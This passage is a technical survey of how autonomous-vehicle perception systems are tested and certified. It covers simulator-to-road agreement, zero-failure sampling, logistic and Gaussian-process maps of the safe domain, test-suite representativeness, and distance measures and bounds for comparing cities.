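A twin can differ from the real street in mundane ways. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examined roadside lidar detectors. The twins had no walking pedestrians, and a simulated frame contained about 220,000 laser points, compared with 50,000 in a real test frame. Correcting such differences improved detection on the real frames used for checking, but typically only a quarter to three quarters of that gain carried over to separate test data. Choices fitted to a handful of objects made the test results worse. A team that adjusts its simulator to match some real scenes therefore needs other real scenes to check the match.

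### The same order with different failure rates

With matched scenes, a tester can check whether the conditions have the same order of difficulty, whether each factor has the same size of effect, and whether the system fails in the same individual scenes. The results of these three checks can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

| Condition | Failure rate in simulator | Failure rate on road |
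|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Day, rain | 0.3% | 3% |
| Night, dry | 0.8% | 8% |
| Night, rain | 2% | 20% |

The conditions rank in the same order in the simulator and on the road, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is also 1, because every road rate is exactly ten times the simulated one. Yet if the highest permitted failure rate is 1%, three conditions pass in the simulator and only one passes on the road. A correlation of 0.9, like the one Beck and colleagues found, therefore can't show that two failure rates are equal, however many conditions it covers.

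The size of an effect depends on whether the tester expresses it as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Going from a dry day to a rainy night multiplies the failure rate by 40 in both columns, but the increase is 1.95 percentage points in the simulator and 19.5 on the road. A tester who wants to know how many more pedestrians the system will miss needs the percentage-point increase.

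For detection distance, the tester can run the same factorial experiment in the simulator and on the track, and treat the place as one more factor. Suppose rain shortens the detection distance by 4 metres in the simulator and by 12 metres on the track. Rain then interacts with the place, and the difference between its two effects is 8 metres. With a standard deviation of 6 metres and 12 runs in each of the four combinations, the standard error of that difference is

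6 × √(4/12) = 3.5 metres

so this experiment could just about detect it. A smaller discrepancy would probably go unnoticed.

The most demanding check is whether individual failures in simulation also occur in reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 simulated scenes inside a real car, using a phone, a drinks can, keys and a baby doll. A network that describes images in words got the same features right and wrong in both versions 89% of the time. The paper concludes that simulation can be a reliable substitute for real scenes during early testing.

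An agreement of 89% can be less impressive than it sounds, though. If a system is right 94% of the time in both versions and its mistakes are completely unrelated, the two results still agree in

0.94² + 0.06² = 89%

of cases. In 1,000 scenes, such a system would fail about 60 times in reality, and the simulator would have predicted only about four of those failures. The share of real failures that also occur in simulation is therefore a better measure than overall agreement.

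### What a ranking allows

If only the ranking of conditions by failure rate carries over from simulation to the road, simulation can't show that any condition belongs to the safe domain, because that requires a failure probability below a stated limit. It also can't supply the values of p(s) needed for the overall failure rate R. It can still help a team decide which conditions to test first on the track, such as rainy nights if they have the highest failure rate in the simulator.

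If a simulator ranks conditions in the correct order of difficulty, a team can also apply the result of a real test in one condition to others. Suppose a system completes 299 track runs in heavy rain without failing, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. If the simulator correctly ranks moderate and light rain as easier, the same limit applies to them without further runs. Likewise, if the system fails too often in moderate rain on the track, the team can rule out heavy rain as well.

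This reasoning works only if the conditions involved are in the right order, and a high correlation over many conditions doesn't guarantee that. In Udacity, DAVE-2 handled high contrast far better than fog, so a tester might assume from a good result in fog that the model would also handle high contrast. In Donkey Car, that assumption would have been wrong, because the car completed 90% of its drives in fog but only 52% with high contrast.

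## How do results become a map of the safe domain?

A test programme measures failures only in the tested conditions, but a car also drives in the conditions between them. If a perception system rarely fails both in dry weather and in rain of 20 mm per hour, most people would assume that it also copes with 10 mm per hour. The map of the safe domain depends on how heavily the tester relies on that assumption.

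### One cell at a time

A tester who assumes nothing about how failure rates in neighbouring conditions are related can divide the conditions into cells, one for each combination of factor levels, and estimate p(s) in each cell from that cell's runs alone. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a cell's failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Ten factors with two levels each give 1,024 cells, so the full table takes about 3.07 million runs, all without a failure. At one run every two minutes, day and night, a test track would need almost twelve years.

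Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If the true rate were exactly 0.1% in every cell, about 51 cells would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that no such cell passes, the tester needs about 9,900 clean runs per cell, or ten million in total. Two levels are also crude, because "rain" would put drizzle and a cloudburst in the same cell.

The table needs so many runs because each cell is estimated without using results from neighboring cells. Thousands of runs in light rain at night don't improve the estimate for moderate rain at night.

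### Borrowing from neighbouring conditions

Logistic regression uses all the runs together. It assumes that the log-odds of failure change in a straight line with each factor:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Log-odds can take any value, so the predicted p stays between 0 and 1. The tester can add a product such as x₁x₂ for each interaction. Ten factors with all 45 pairwise interactions need 56 coefficients, compared with 1,024 separate failure rates in the table.

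In a hypothetical example, a system must detect a pedestrian at 50 metres at night, and its log-odds of missing the pedestrian are −7 + 0.1x in rain of x mm per hour.

| Rain (mm per hour) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.67% | 1.8% | 11.9% |

The failure probability reaches 1% at a rain rate of 24 mm per hour. Because a single line is fitted to the results at all rain rates, runs at 50 mm per hour also help to estimate the failure rate at 20 mm per hour.

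A Gaussian process fits a curve without setting its shape in advance, assuming only that nearby conditions have similar values. The correlation between the values at two conditions falls with the distance d between them, commonly as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. The estimate for an untested condition depends mostly on the nearest tests, and its standard deviation grows with the distance from them.

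For example, a tester starts with a standard deviation of 8 metres for the average detection distance at every rain rate, then measures that distance very precisely at 10 mm per hour. If the length scale ℓ is also 10 mm per hour, the standard deviation remaining at a rain rate d away from the tested one is 8√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)) metres. That is 3.8 metres at 15 mm per hour, 6.4 metres at 20 and 7.9 metres at 30, where the measurement has barely reduced the uncertainty. For pass/fail results, the Gaussian process describes the log-odds, and a computer approximates the answer.

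Logistic regression's uncertainty also grows far from the data, but it covers only the height and slope of the line, not whether the line is straight.

### Where smoothness fails

Both models need fewer runs because they assume that the failure probability changes gradually. This is plausible for rain, since slightly heavier rain usually blurs an image slightly more. But software contains thresholds. For example, a camera that switches its exposure mode at a certain light level may behave quite differently above and below that level.

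Narrow problems are also easy to miss. Suppose glare blinds a camera only when the sun is between 8 and 12 degrees above the horizon, and the tester has good results at 5 and 15 degrees. With a length scale of 10 degrees, the Gaussian process's uncertainty at 10 degrees is only 17% of what it was before any tests. With a length scale of 3 degrees, it is still 94%. Software normally picks the length scale that best fits the results, but tests at 5 and 15 degrees can't reveal a problem that lies entirely between them.

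For some factors, it isn't clear which conditions count as "nearby". Rain rates have a natural order, but a pedestrian with an umbrella is not obviously closer to a cyclist than to a person in a wheelchair. It is safest to give every known threshold its own factor and to keep some runs at randomly chosen conditions to check the model's predictions.

### Searching for the boundary

The map needs precision mainly where the failure probability is close to the permitted limit, so boundary search concentrates the runs there. If the limit is 1%, it hardly matters whether the system fails in 0.09% or 0.2% of dry encounters, or in 10% or 14% of encounters in a cloudburst.

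The tester first tests a few widely spaced conditions, fits a model to the results and calculates the upper confidence limit on p(s) at every rain rate. The next runs are at the rain rate where that limit reaches 1%. The tester then refits the model with the new results, finds where the limit now reaches 1% and repeats the process.

If failures in the invented system above occurred exactly as often as the formula predicts, the search would go roughly as follows. The upper limit is the 95% limit from a logistic regression.

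| Round | New runs | Total runs | Upper limit reaches 1% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 each at 0, 25 and 50 mm per hour | 1,500 | 15.6 mm per hour |
| 2 | 500 at 16 | 2,000 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 500 at 18 | 2,500 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 2,000 at 19 | 4,500 | 20.8 |

With more testing, the rainfall limit of the safe domain rises from 15.6 to 20.8 mm per hour. It approaches the true boundary of 24 mm per hour more and more slowly, and at some point keeping the car out of heavy rain is cheaper than testing further.

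These figures depend heavily on the straight-line assumption. In the first round, about 60 of the expected 66 failures occur at 50 mm per hour, so the estimate for moderate rain comes largely from results in much heavier rain. If the true curve bends, the boundary can be in the wrong place even if the confidence interval is narrow.

Another problem arises if a tester checks the limit after every round and stops as soon as it looks good. The limit no longer has 95% confidence, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck. The tester can guard against both problems by making a fixed number of new runs just inside the boundary, separate from those used in the search.

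With several factors, the boundary becomes a curve or a surface. The system may tolerate heavier rain by day than at night, and less rain when the pedestrian wears a dark coat. The tester then has to choose which part of the boundary to refine, and a sensible place to start is where driving conditions cross it most often.

### Domains drawn from recorded data

Two published methods derive a domain from records instead of designed tests. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with conditions that a system has already encountered. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded condition as a point and surround it with a bell-shaped "affinity" that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the affinities as

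α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

so a condition with an affinity of 0.6 to one point and 0.5 to another scores 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. If the records also include conditions known to lie outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bells until those conditions score low enough.

The researchers set the threshold using records they held back. With 99 such records and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new record of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%. This guarantee limits only how often the method wrongly excludes a valid condition, and it depends on future conditions coming from the same source as the recorded ones.

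Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they knew the correct domain. For the vertical part of the system, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the domain, but with the 10% threshold it accepted only 59% of the points in the domain. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the recorded states didn't cover large parts of the domain.

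The affinity method was much better than a convex hull at excluding a gap in the data. The researchers created the gap by removing the states in which two aircraft are at nearly the same height seconds before they pass. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the remaining points, wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from the gap. The affinity method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of the removed states.

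The calculation doesn't include whether the system succeeded or failed. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows where operational data are dense, and a dangerous condition that occurs in the records stays inside the domain. The method can help a developer write an ODD, but it can't find the safe domain.

The other method does use failures. In *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) describe driving as a series of states. When one car follows another, the state is the two speeds and the gap. The researchers discard states that can lead to a recorded collision and wrap the rest in an alpha shape, which is like the outline a ball traces as it rolls around a cloud of points. A very large ball traces the convex hull, while a smaller one also follows the hollows.

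They then replay the recorded steps from one state to the next. After N consecutive steps that stay inside the shape, they state with confidence 1 − β that the probability of leaving it in one step is at most

ε = 1 − exp(ln β / N)

which is the zero-failure formula solved for the failure rate. For human drivers following another vehicle on German motorways, at 99.9% confidence, ε is 0.000057 for cars and 0.00030 for trucks.

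The guarantee assumes that the recorded steps are independent samples of ordinary traffic and that each state depends only on the one before. Weng and colleagues warn that their real-world datasets may not meet these assumptions. A more basic problem is that the same data both define the domain and test it. When a record has no collisions, the shape is built to enclose every recorded state, so every replayed step stays inside it. The formula needs a domain fixed before the test, for example one built from half of the record and checked on the other half.

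The size of ε is also easy to misread because ε is a limit per step. Weng and colleagues compare it with a fatality rate per mile, inferred from the distance driven, which is 0.0034 for the motorway cars. They present the much smaller ε as a more precise assessment. If the record had ten steps a second, a car at 30 metres per second would take about 540 steps per mile, and the limit on the chance of leaving the domain would be about 3% per mile.

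One of their comparisons is useful whether or not the guarantee holds. They simulated two drivers, one who followed closely but could brake hard, and one who kept a long gap but could brake only gently. In ordinary simulated traffic, the gentle driver's safe domain covered 33% of the possible states and the hard-braking driver's covered 26%. In a standard set of emergency-braking tests, where the car ahead behaved more aggressively, the gentle driver's domain covered only 6% and the hard-braking driver's 20%. The domain therefore depends on the surrounding traffic as well as on the driver. It describes driving, not perception, and it does not show the effect of rain because the method treats weather as an unmeasured disturbance.

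### One classifier, three scores

A map of p(s) shows where a system is safe, but an operator also wants to know how often it will fail in a particular place. This is the overall rate R, which depends on the frequencies P(s) as well as on the system, as we saw with towns A and B.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tells dogs from cats. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer in Germany has been promised 90% overall. Two testers each use 1,000 images.

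| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the program and the other would reject it, although neither made a mistake in the testing. Both sets have full coverage because they include every relevant kind of animal, but they aren't representative because the proportions differ from those in Germany. A random sample is representative but can miss rare conditions.

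### Frequencies for a railway

One ratio is enough for two kinds of animal, but a railway has too many combinations to count. Wiesbrock, who works at a Berlin software-testing company, starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations. His example for automatic trains includes weather, tracks, signals, road crossings, stations, forests and moving vehicles. Each track has a category, such as urban or high-speed, and three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction.

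Each combination of properties is a class that needs a probability. Wiesbrock calls the ontology with these probabilities a probabilistically extended ontology. A full table of conditional probabilities would be impossible to maintain, so the modeller enters two simpler kinds of information.

Marginal frequencies describe how often each value occurs regardless of everything else, such as how often it snows in a year. A weather service or railway institute can often supply them. Dependencies describe how properties are related. For example, it doesn't snow when it is warm, temperature rises towards midday, and high-speed lines have gentle curves. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that keeps the marginal frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible. The modeller can add noise where a dependency is loose.

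Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, it would be warm and snowy 3.5% of the time. Under the rule that snow falls only in the cold, the full 5% belongs to cold weather, which leaves 25% for cold weather without snow and 70% for warm weather.

In this example, the marginal frequencies and the rule leave only one possible answer, though usually they leave many. In the invented town B, 40% of encounters happen at night and 30% in rain. With those two figures fixed, R could be anywhere from 0.98%, if it never rained at night, to 3.26%, if it rained only at night. A modeller can therefore get every marginal frequency right and still be wrong about R by a factor of three.

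To create test cases, the computer samples a track category, then the properties that depend on it, and so on. This produces an abstract case such as "fast car". If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, the computer then picks a speed in that range, such as 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the resulting test case into images. The classes should be narrow enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, although Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice.

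Because the cases have the right proportions, ordinary statistics can determine when to stop. One of Wiesbrock's rules suits a system with an expected failure rate p of about half the permitted rate p₀:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5% (z = 1.645), the test needs about 3,130 cases, and the system passes with up to 22 failures. The zero-failure test needs only 299 cases, but a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time, compared with about 95% for the longer test.

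Even so, the rule limits only the average. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million, and if the two groups are equally common, its average just about meets the requirement. He rightly concludes that the limit should apply to each group separately, with tests that fix skin colour and draw everything else from the model. But every group with its own limit also needs its own set of tests, so the number of tests grows back towards what the table of cells required.

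### Typical cases and hard cases

Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial tests for learned systems because they include combinations regardless of how often these occur. A combinatorial test of the animal classifier would include about as many short-snouted dogs as long-snouted ones, whatever the proportions in Germany. His objection is correct if someone uses the share of passed tests to estimate R. It doesn't apply to the search for a boundary, where the tester wants many runs in conditions that are rare on the road.

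Testers can serve both aims by reweighting the results afterwards, as importance sampling does for a failure search. Wiesbrock recommends this for existing test results, once the tester has assigned each test to its class. The correction gives 90.7% for either tester's images.

In the invented town A, where 2% of encounters happen on wet nights, a designed test can even give the better estimate of both quantities.

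| | 1,000 runs in town A's proportions | 250 runs in each of the four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on wet nights | 20 | 250 |
| Standard error of the wet-night failure rate | 6.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error of R after weighting | 0.26 points | 0.22 points |

The designed test spends more of its runs on dry and wet nights, which together cause most failures, and fewer on dry days, where there is little to learn. The same results give an estimate for town B once the tester replaces the weights.

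Reweighting can also reduce precision. Only 100 of Tester 1's 1,000 images show dogs, but dogs make up 43% of the animals in Germany and cause most of the errors. After reweighting, the estimate is only about as precise as one from a third as many representative images. Wiesbrock therefore warns that testers have to recalculate statistical significance after reweighting.

Weighting cannot make up for a class with no tests, so every class has to be tested first. The runs within each class also have to vary as much as the real cases do.

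### How representative is a test suite?

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how far the proportions in a test suite differ from those in the target operational domain (TOD), counting only conditions inside the ODD. Its main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two frequencies in each class. The distance runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. For Wiesbrock's testers it is 0.33 and 0.47.

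A low value supports using the raw pass rate as an estimate of R. A suite built by boundary search should get a high value. This is not a problem if the tester reweights the results, so removing hard cases just to lower the value would be a mistake.

The true frequencies on the road are unknown, so the researchers estimate them by combining a prior guess with observed counts:

estimated frequency = (n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n)

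where y is the guessed frequency, k the number of observations in the class and n the total number of observations. The weight n₀ is the number of observations the guess is worth. Since nobody knows the right weight, they try a range of values and report the distance as an interval. A wide interval means that the answer depends on the guess and that the tester needs more data from the road.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a synthetic example with 32 classes and 1,600 scenarios, which deliberately over-represents adverse weather, urban roads, night, heavy traffic and low speeds. With n₀ between 5 and 20, the distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

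Distances this small are surprising for a suite with deliberately distorted proportions. The distance almost exactly doubles whenever n₀ doubles, so it would be practically zero without the prior guess. This can happen only if the road observations have the same proportions as the suite, which suggests that the suite's own counts were used in place of road data. The over-weighting that the researchers describe gives a distance of about 0.11 from the road frequencies they originally assumed, at least 20 times the published values.

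The interval also reflects only the choice of n₀, not sampling error. Even if a suite matched the road perfectly, the distance measured from 1,600 independent observations of the road would typically be about 0.05 by chance. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not that the method can identify a representative suite.

The researchers call the example intentionally simplified and note that test suites and estimates of the TOD often come from the same limited data. If a fleet never recorded fog, fog would be missing from both sets of frequencies and add nothing to the distance.

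## In what space can two operating environments be compared?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the total variation distance between a test suite and the road, but the same measure can compare two cities. Suppose a robotaxi company has tested its perception system thoroughly in one city and wants to open in another. If this distance between the cities is small, much of the old evidence might still apply. The distance depends on what the company records about each city.

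A comparison space is a set of coordinates used to describe both environments and calculate a distance between them. Three kinds are in use, and two cities can be close together in one but far apart in another.

| Comparison space | Data needed | Who can inspect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described conditions, such as weather and road type | Maps, weather records, traffic counts | Anyone | Factors that nobody listed |
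| Features that a network computes | Unlabelled sensor recordings from both places, and the network | Mostly the developer | Whatever the network fails to extract |
| Measured performance | Test runs in both places, with the true positions of the objects | Anyone who gets the results and the pass criteria | Conditions that nobody tested |

### Described conditions

A company can compare described conditions before it sends any cars to the new city. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute built an online tool for this with NIST funding. It covers 30 large US cities and, according to NIST (2022), shows ODD elements such as monthly weather, route types and crash data. A user can, for example, compare Chicago with San Francisco or New York, or change the permitted speed limits and road types to see how much of the road network the car could still use.

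Virginia Tech (2022) calls the tool a prototype, and one of its developers describes it as "a starting point for conversations". The crash data cover ten years of police-reported crashes in which someone died within 30 days. They are useful for judging how severe a failure might be but are weak evidence about perception, because a junction where drunk drivers crash may be easy for a camera to interpret.

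*Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) treats an operational design domain (ODD) as a product of sets. One of its examples permits motorways and country roads, any weather except fog, at least two lanes, and lanes 2.5 to 4 metres wide. The permitted roads are two of three road types, or 67%, but a developer probably cares more about their share of actual roads. If motorways make up 25% of road kilometres and country roads 40%, that share is 65%.

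To compare two ODDs, Kaiser and colleagues suggest the Jaccard index, which is the intersection over union from image segmentation applied to sets of conditions:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A permits motorways and country roads and B permits motorways and city streets, they share one road type out of three, so J is 1/3. Weighted by road kilometres, J is 0.25.

The index can be zero even when two ODDs share some attribute values. Suppose one system drives only on motorways and another only on city streets, but both accept the same lane widths. Kaiser and colleagues say that these ODDs have some overlap, but by their own definition there is none and the index is zero, because no road is both a motorway and a city street. They advise comparing ODDs one attribute at a time, which avoids this problem but leaves out how the attributes combine. The way they combine could change R by a factor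 of three in town B.

Two operating environments can overlap heavily and still differ greatly in how often the driver has to take over. Kaiser and colleagues planned a trip from Aachen through Berlin to a town near Munich for a system that drives on motorways. If the system could handle every motorway situation, it would drive 1,206 km and the driver would have to take over twice. If its ODD excluded places where a lane ends, it would still drive 1,117 km, or 93% as far, but the driver would have to take over 258 times. The longest stretch without a takeover would fall from 5.7 hours to about ten minutes.

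The Jaccard index also depends only on which conditions an ODD permits. The invented towns A and B from earlier have the same four conditions, so their index is 1, although the same network fails three times as often in town B. Comparing the towns properly requires knowing how often each condition occurs in each town.

The choice of units can also change which city counts as closer. Suppose the home city has 600 mm of rain a year and 15% of its driving is at night. One candidate city has 650 mm and 50%, and another has 900 mm and 15%. If the company uses straight-line distance and records night driving as a fraction, the first candidate is closer when rain is in millimetres, but the second is closer when rain is in metres. This sensitivity to scale is one reason *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) learns its measure of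 similarity between cities from data.

### Features computed by a network

To compare cities by features, the company records driving in both and runs the recordings through a network. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and each city's images form a cloud of points. Nobody has to name the conditions or mark the pedestrians, so a kind of street lamp that no taxonomy includes can still affect the comparison.

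A 2024 flyer from Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, describes a related way to compare the behaviour of road users at two junctions. The method uses an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to group the traffic situations at the junctions into clusters. A cluster found at only one junction indicates behaviour that occurs only there. The flyer gives no test results.

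Harmless differences between environments can increase a feature distance. If taxis are yellow in one city and white in the other, the distance grows, even though the system may detect pedestrians equally well in both.

The opposite error, where two environments seem closer than they are, is more dangerous. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at night because it computes nearly the same features for her as for an empty road. A city where many pedestrians wear dark coats will then seem close to a city where none do, because the features lack the information needed to tell them apart. Features from a different network might contain that information, but they would not describe the system under test.

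### Measured performance

In a performance space, the coordinates are results, such as the failure rate at each combination of rain and light. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses such a space. It tests two driving networks in the CARLA simulator by day, at sunset and at night, with different amounts of cloud, rain and fog, and derives the ODD from how well the networks met set requirements.

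These coordinates are the most relevant to safety, and an outsider can understand a failure rate without understanding the network. They are also the most expensive, because the company has to test in the new city before it can place that city in the space. It therefore can't use a performance comparison to decide whether to skip those tests. A software update can also change both cities' coordinates even when the cities themselves haven't changed.

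### Measuring the distance

Once the company has chosen a space, it needs a formula for comparing environments in it. Three invented cities (the company's home city, Norton and Weston) help to show what the common formulas measure. Each city has only three conditions: clear weather by day, rain by day, and night in any weather. The system fails in 0.1% of encounters in clear weather, 0.2% in rain and 2% at night.

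| | Clear | Rain | Night | Overall failure rate R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability p(s) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | |
| Home | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.0031 |
| Norton | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.0051 |
| Weston | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.0033 |

In symbols, with frequencies P in one city and Q in the other, the total variation distance from earlier is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

This distance is the largest difference between the two cities in the probability of any group of conditions. Rain and night together make up 30% of encounters at home and 50% in both Norton and Weston, so both cities are at a distance of 0.2 from home.

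The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each city with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(s) log₂(P(s)/M(s)) + ½ Σ Q(s) log₂(Q(s)/M(s))

Suppose someone picks one of the two cities by tossing a coin and reports a random condition from it. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that this report gives about which city was picked. It is 0 if the cities have the same distribution of conditions and 1 if they have no conditions in common.

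Neither formula takes account of how different two conditions are. If it rains 10% of the time in two cities, at 2 mm per hour in one and 50 mm per hour in the other, both have a total variation of 0.1 from a city that is always dry. The Wasserstein distance treats the frequencies as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one city's piles into the other's:

W(P, Q) = min Σ γ(s, t) c(s, t)

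Here γ(s, t) is the share moved from condition s to condition t, and c(s, t) is the cost of moving it. If the cost is the difference in rain rate, the distances from the dry city are 0.2 and 5 mm per hour. A different choice of cost can reverse the result.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a measure of similarity, k, also called a kernel. A common kernel is 1 for two identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula is

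MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are random points from one city, Y and Y′ are random points from the other, and E is the average. If points from the same city are no more alike than points from different cities, the result is zero. MMD works directly on clouds of features, but it depends on how quickly the similarity falls with distance.

Researchers often compare image features using the Fréchet distance between bell curves. They fit a multidimensional bell curve to each cloud, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (here a matrix, not a sum), and calculate

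F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two clouds with the same mean and covariance therefore have a distance of zero, even if one is a single blob and the other two separate clumps. (A different measure, for time series such as the paths of two vehicles, is also called the Fréchet distance and appears in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026).)

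The classifier-based distance comes from a guessing game. The company trains a classifier to tell which city each image came from. If its error rate is e, averaged over the two cities, the distance is

D = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance D ranges from 0, when the classifier is only guessing (e = 0.5), to 2, when it separates the two cities perfectly. A classifier that sees only the three conditions can best tell the home city from either Norton or Weston by answering "home" whenever the weather is clear. It is right 70% of the time for the home city and 50% of the time for the other, so e is 0.4 and D is 0.4, twice the total variation. With real images, a classifier could probably separate two cities almost perfectly by their street signs, and D would be close to 2 even if the system worked equally well in both.

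Four of these distances can be computed from the frequencies alone, if the MMD's kernel k is 1 when two conditions are the same and 0 when they differ.

| Compared with home | Norton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Classifier-based distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Increase in failure rate R | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |

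The failure rate rises ten times as much in Norton as in Weston. Yet total variation and the classifier-based distance are the same for both cities, and the other two distances put Weston further from the home city. Norton has twice as much night driving as the home city and Weston has twice as much rain, but the formulas don't account for which of these is dangerous for this system.

### A bound on the error in a new environment

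A distance could still be useful if it guaranteed a maximum error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a guarantee for classifiers with two possible answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D̂ + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε_T(h) | Error rate of the classifier h in the new environment |
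| ε_S(h) | Its error rate in the environment where it was trained |
| ½D̂ | Half the estimated distance between the environments, from unlabelled images |
| The square root | An allowance for having only m images from each environment; v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of possible classifiers is |
| λ | The sum of the error rates, in the two environments, of the best single classifier in the family |

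The distance in this bound is related to the guessing game. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate in each environment, and the distance is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose errors in the two environments add up to λ. In the new environment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree there at a rate at most ½D higher than in the old environment. In the old environment, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound without its square root term, which accounts for estimating D from samples.

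Every term in the bound is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a perception system. The distance term is a problem even if λ is zero, the company has unlimited images, and Norton and Weston differ from home only in their mix of conditions. With a family flexible enough to recognise clear weather, ½D is 0.2, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 0.2031 in both cities, although the true rates are 0.0051 and 0.0033. The bound is this high because it must cover a system that always fails in the conditions that became more common. The company could certify an error rate below 1% only in cities whose total variation distance from home was below 0.007.

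The allowance for limited data, which is the square-root term, is much worse. If the VC dimension is one million, which is modest for a neural network, and the company has a million images from each city, the term is about 21.5, far above 1, the highest possible error rate. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about ten trillion images from each city.

Estimating λ requires labelled images from the new environment, and with those the company could measure its system's error rate there directly. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the correct labels follow the same rule in both environments and the family contains that rule, but nobody can check this for pedestrians. The distance is also hard to calculate, because it requires finding the worst pair among all possible networks. A search that misses this pair underestimates the distance, which is unsafe because the environments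 then look more similar than they are. The distance also depends on the family of classifiers, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows that two families can give very different distances for the same pair of environments.

Later bounds have not solved these problems. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound for a real case. They picked four approaches that looked practical and tested them on two tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, which they had designed to satisfy the usual assumptions. All four bounds were above 1, so they guaranteed nothing.

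The bounds became much tighter when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation, but the tightest bound needed labels from the new environment. The second tightest reweights the training images, as importance sampling does, and they assumed the weights were known exactly. It also limits only the average error over many slightly different versions of a network, not the error of the one version a car runs.

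### The operating envelope

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, use Ben-David's bound as a guiding principle instead of calculating its value. They shorten it to

ε_T ≤ ε_S + d_T + C

where d_T is the distance to the new environment and C stands for everything else. The operating envelope is then the set of environments with d_T no greater than a threshold d*. (NIST uses a similar term differently. Griffor, Wollman and Greer (2021), in *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1*, propose an "Operating Envelope Specification" that builds on the ODD.)

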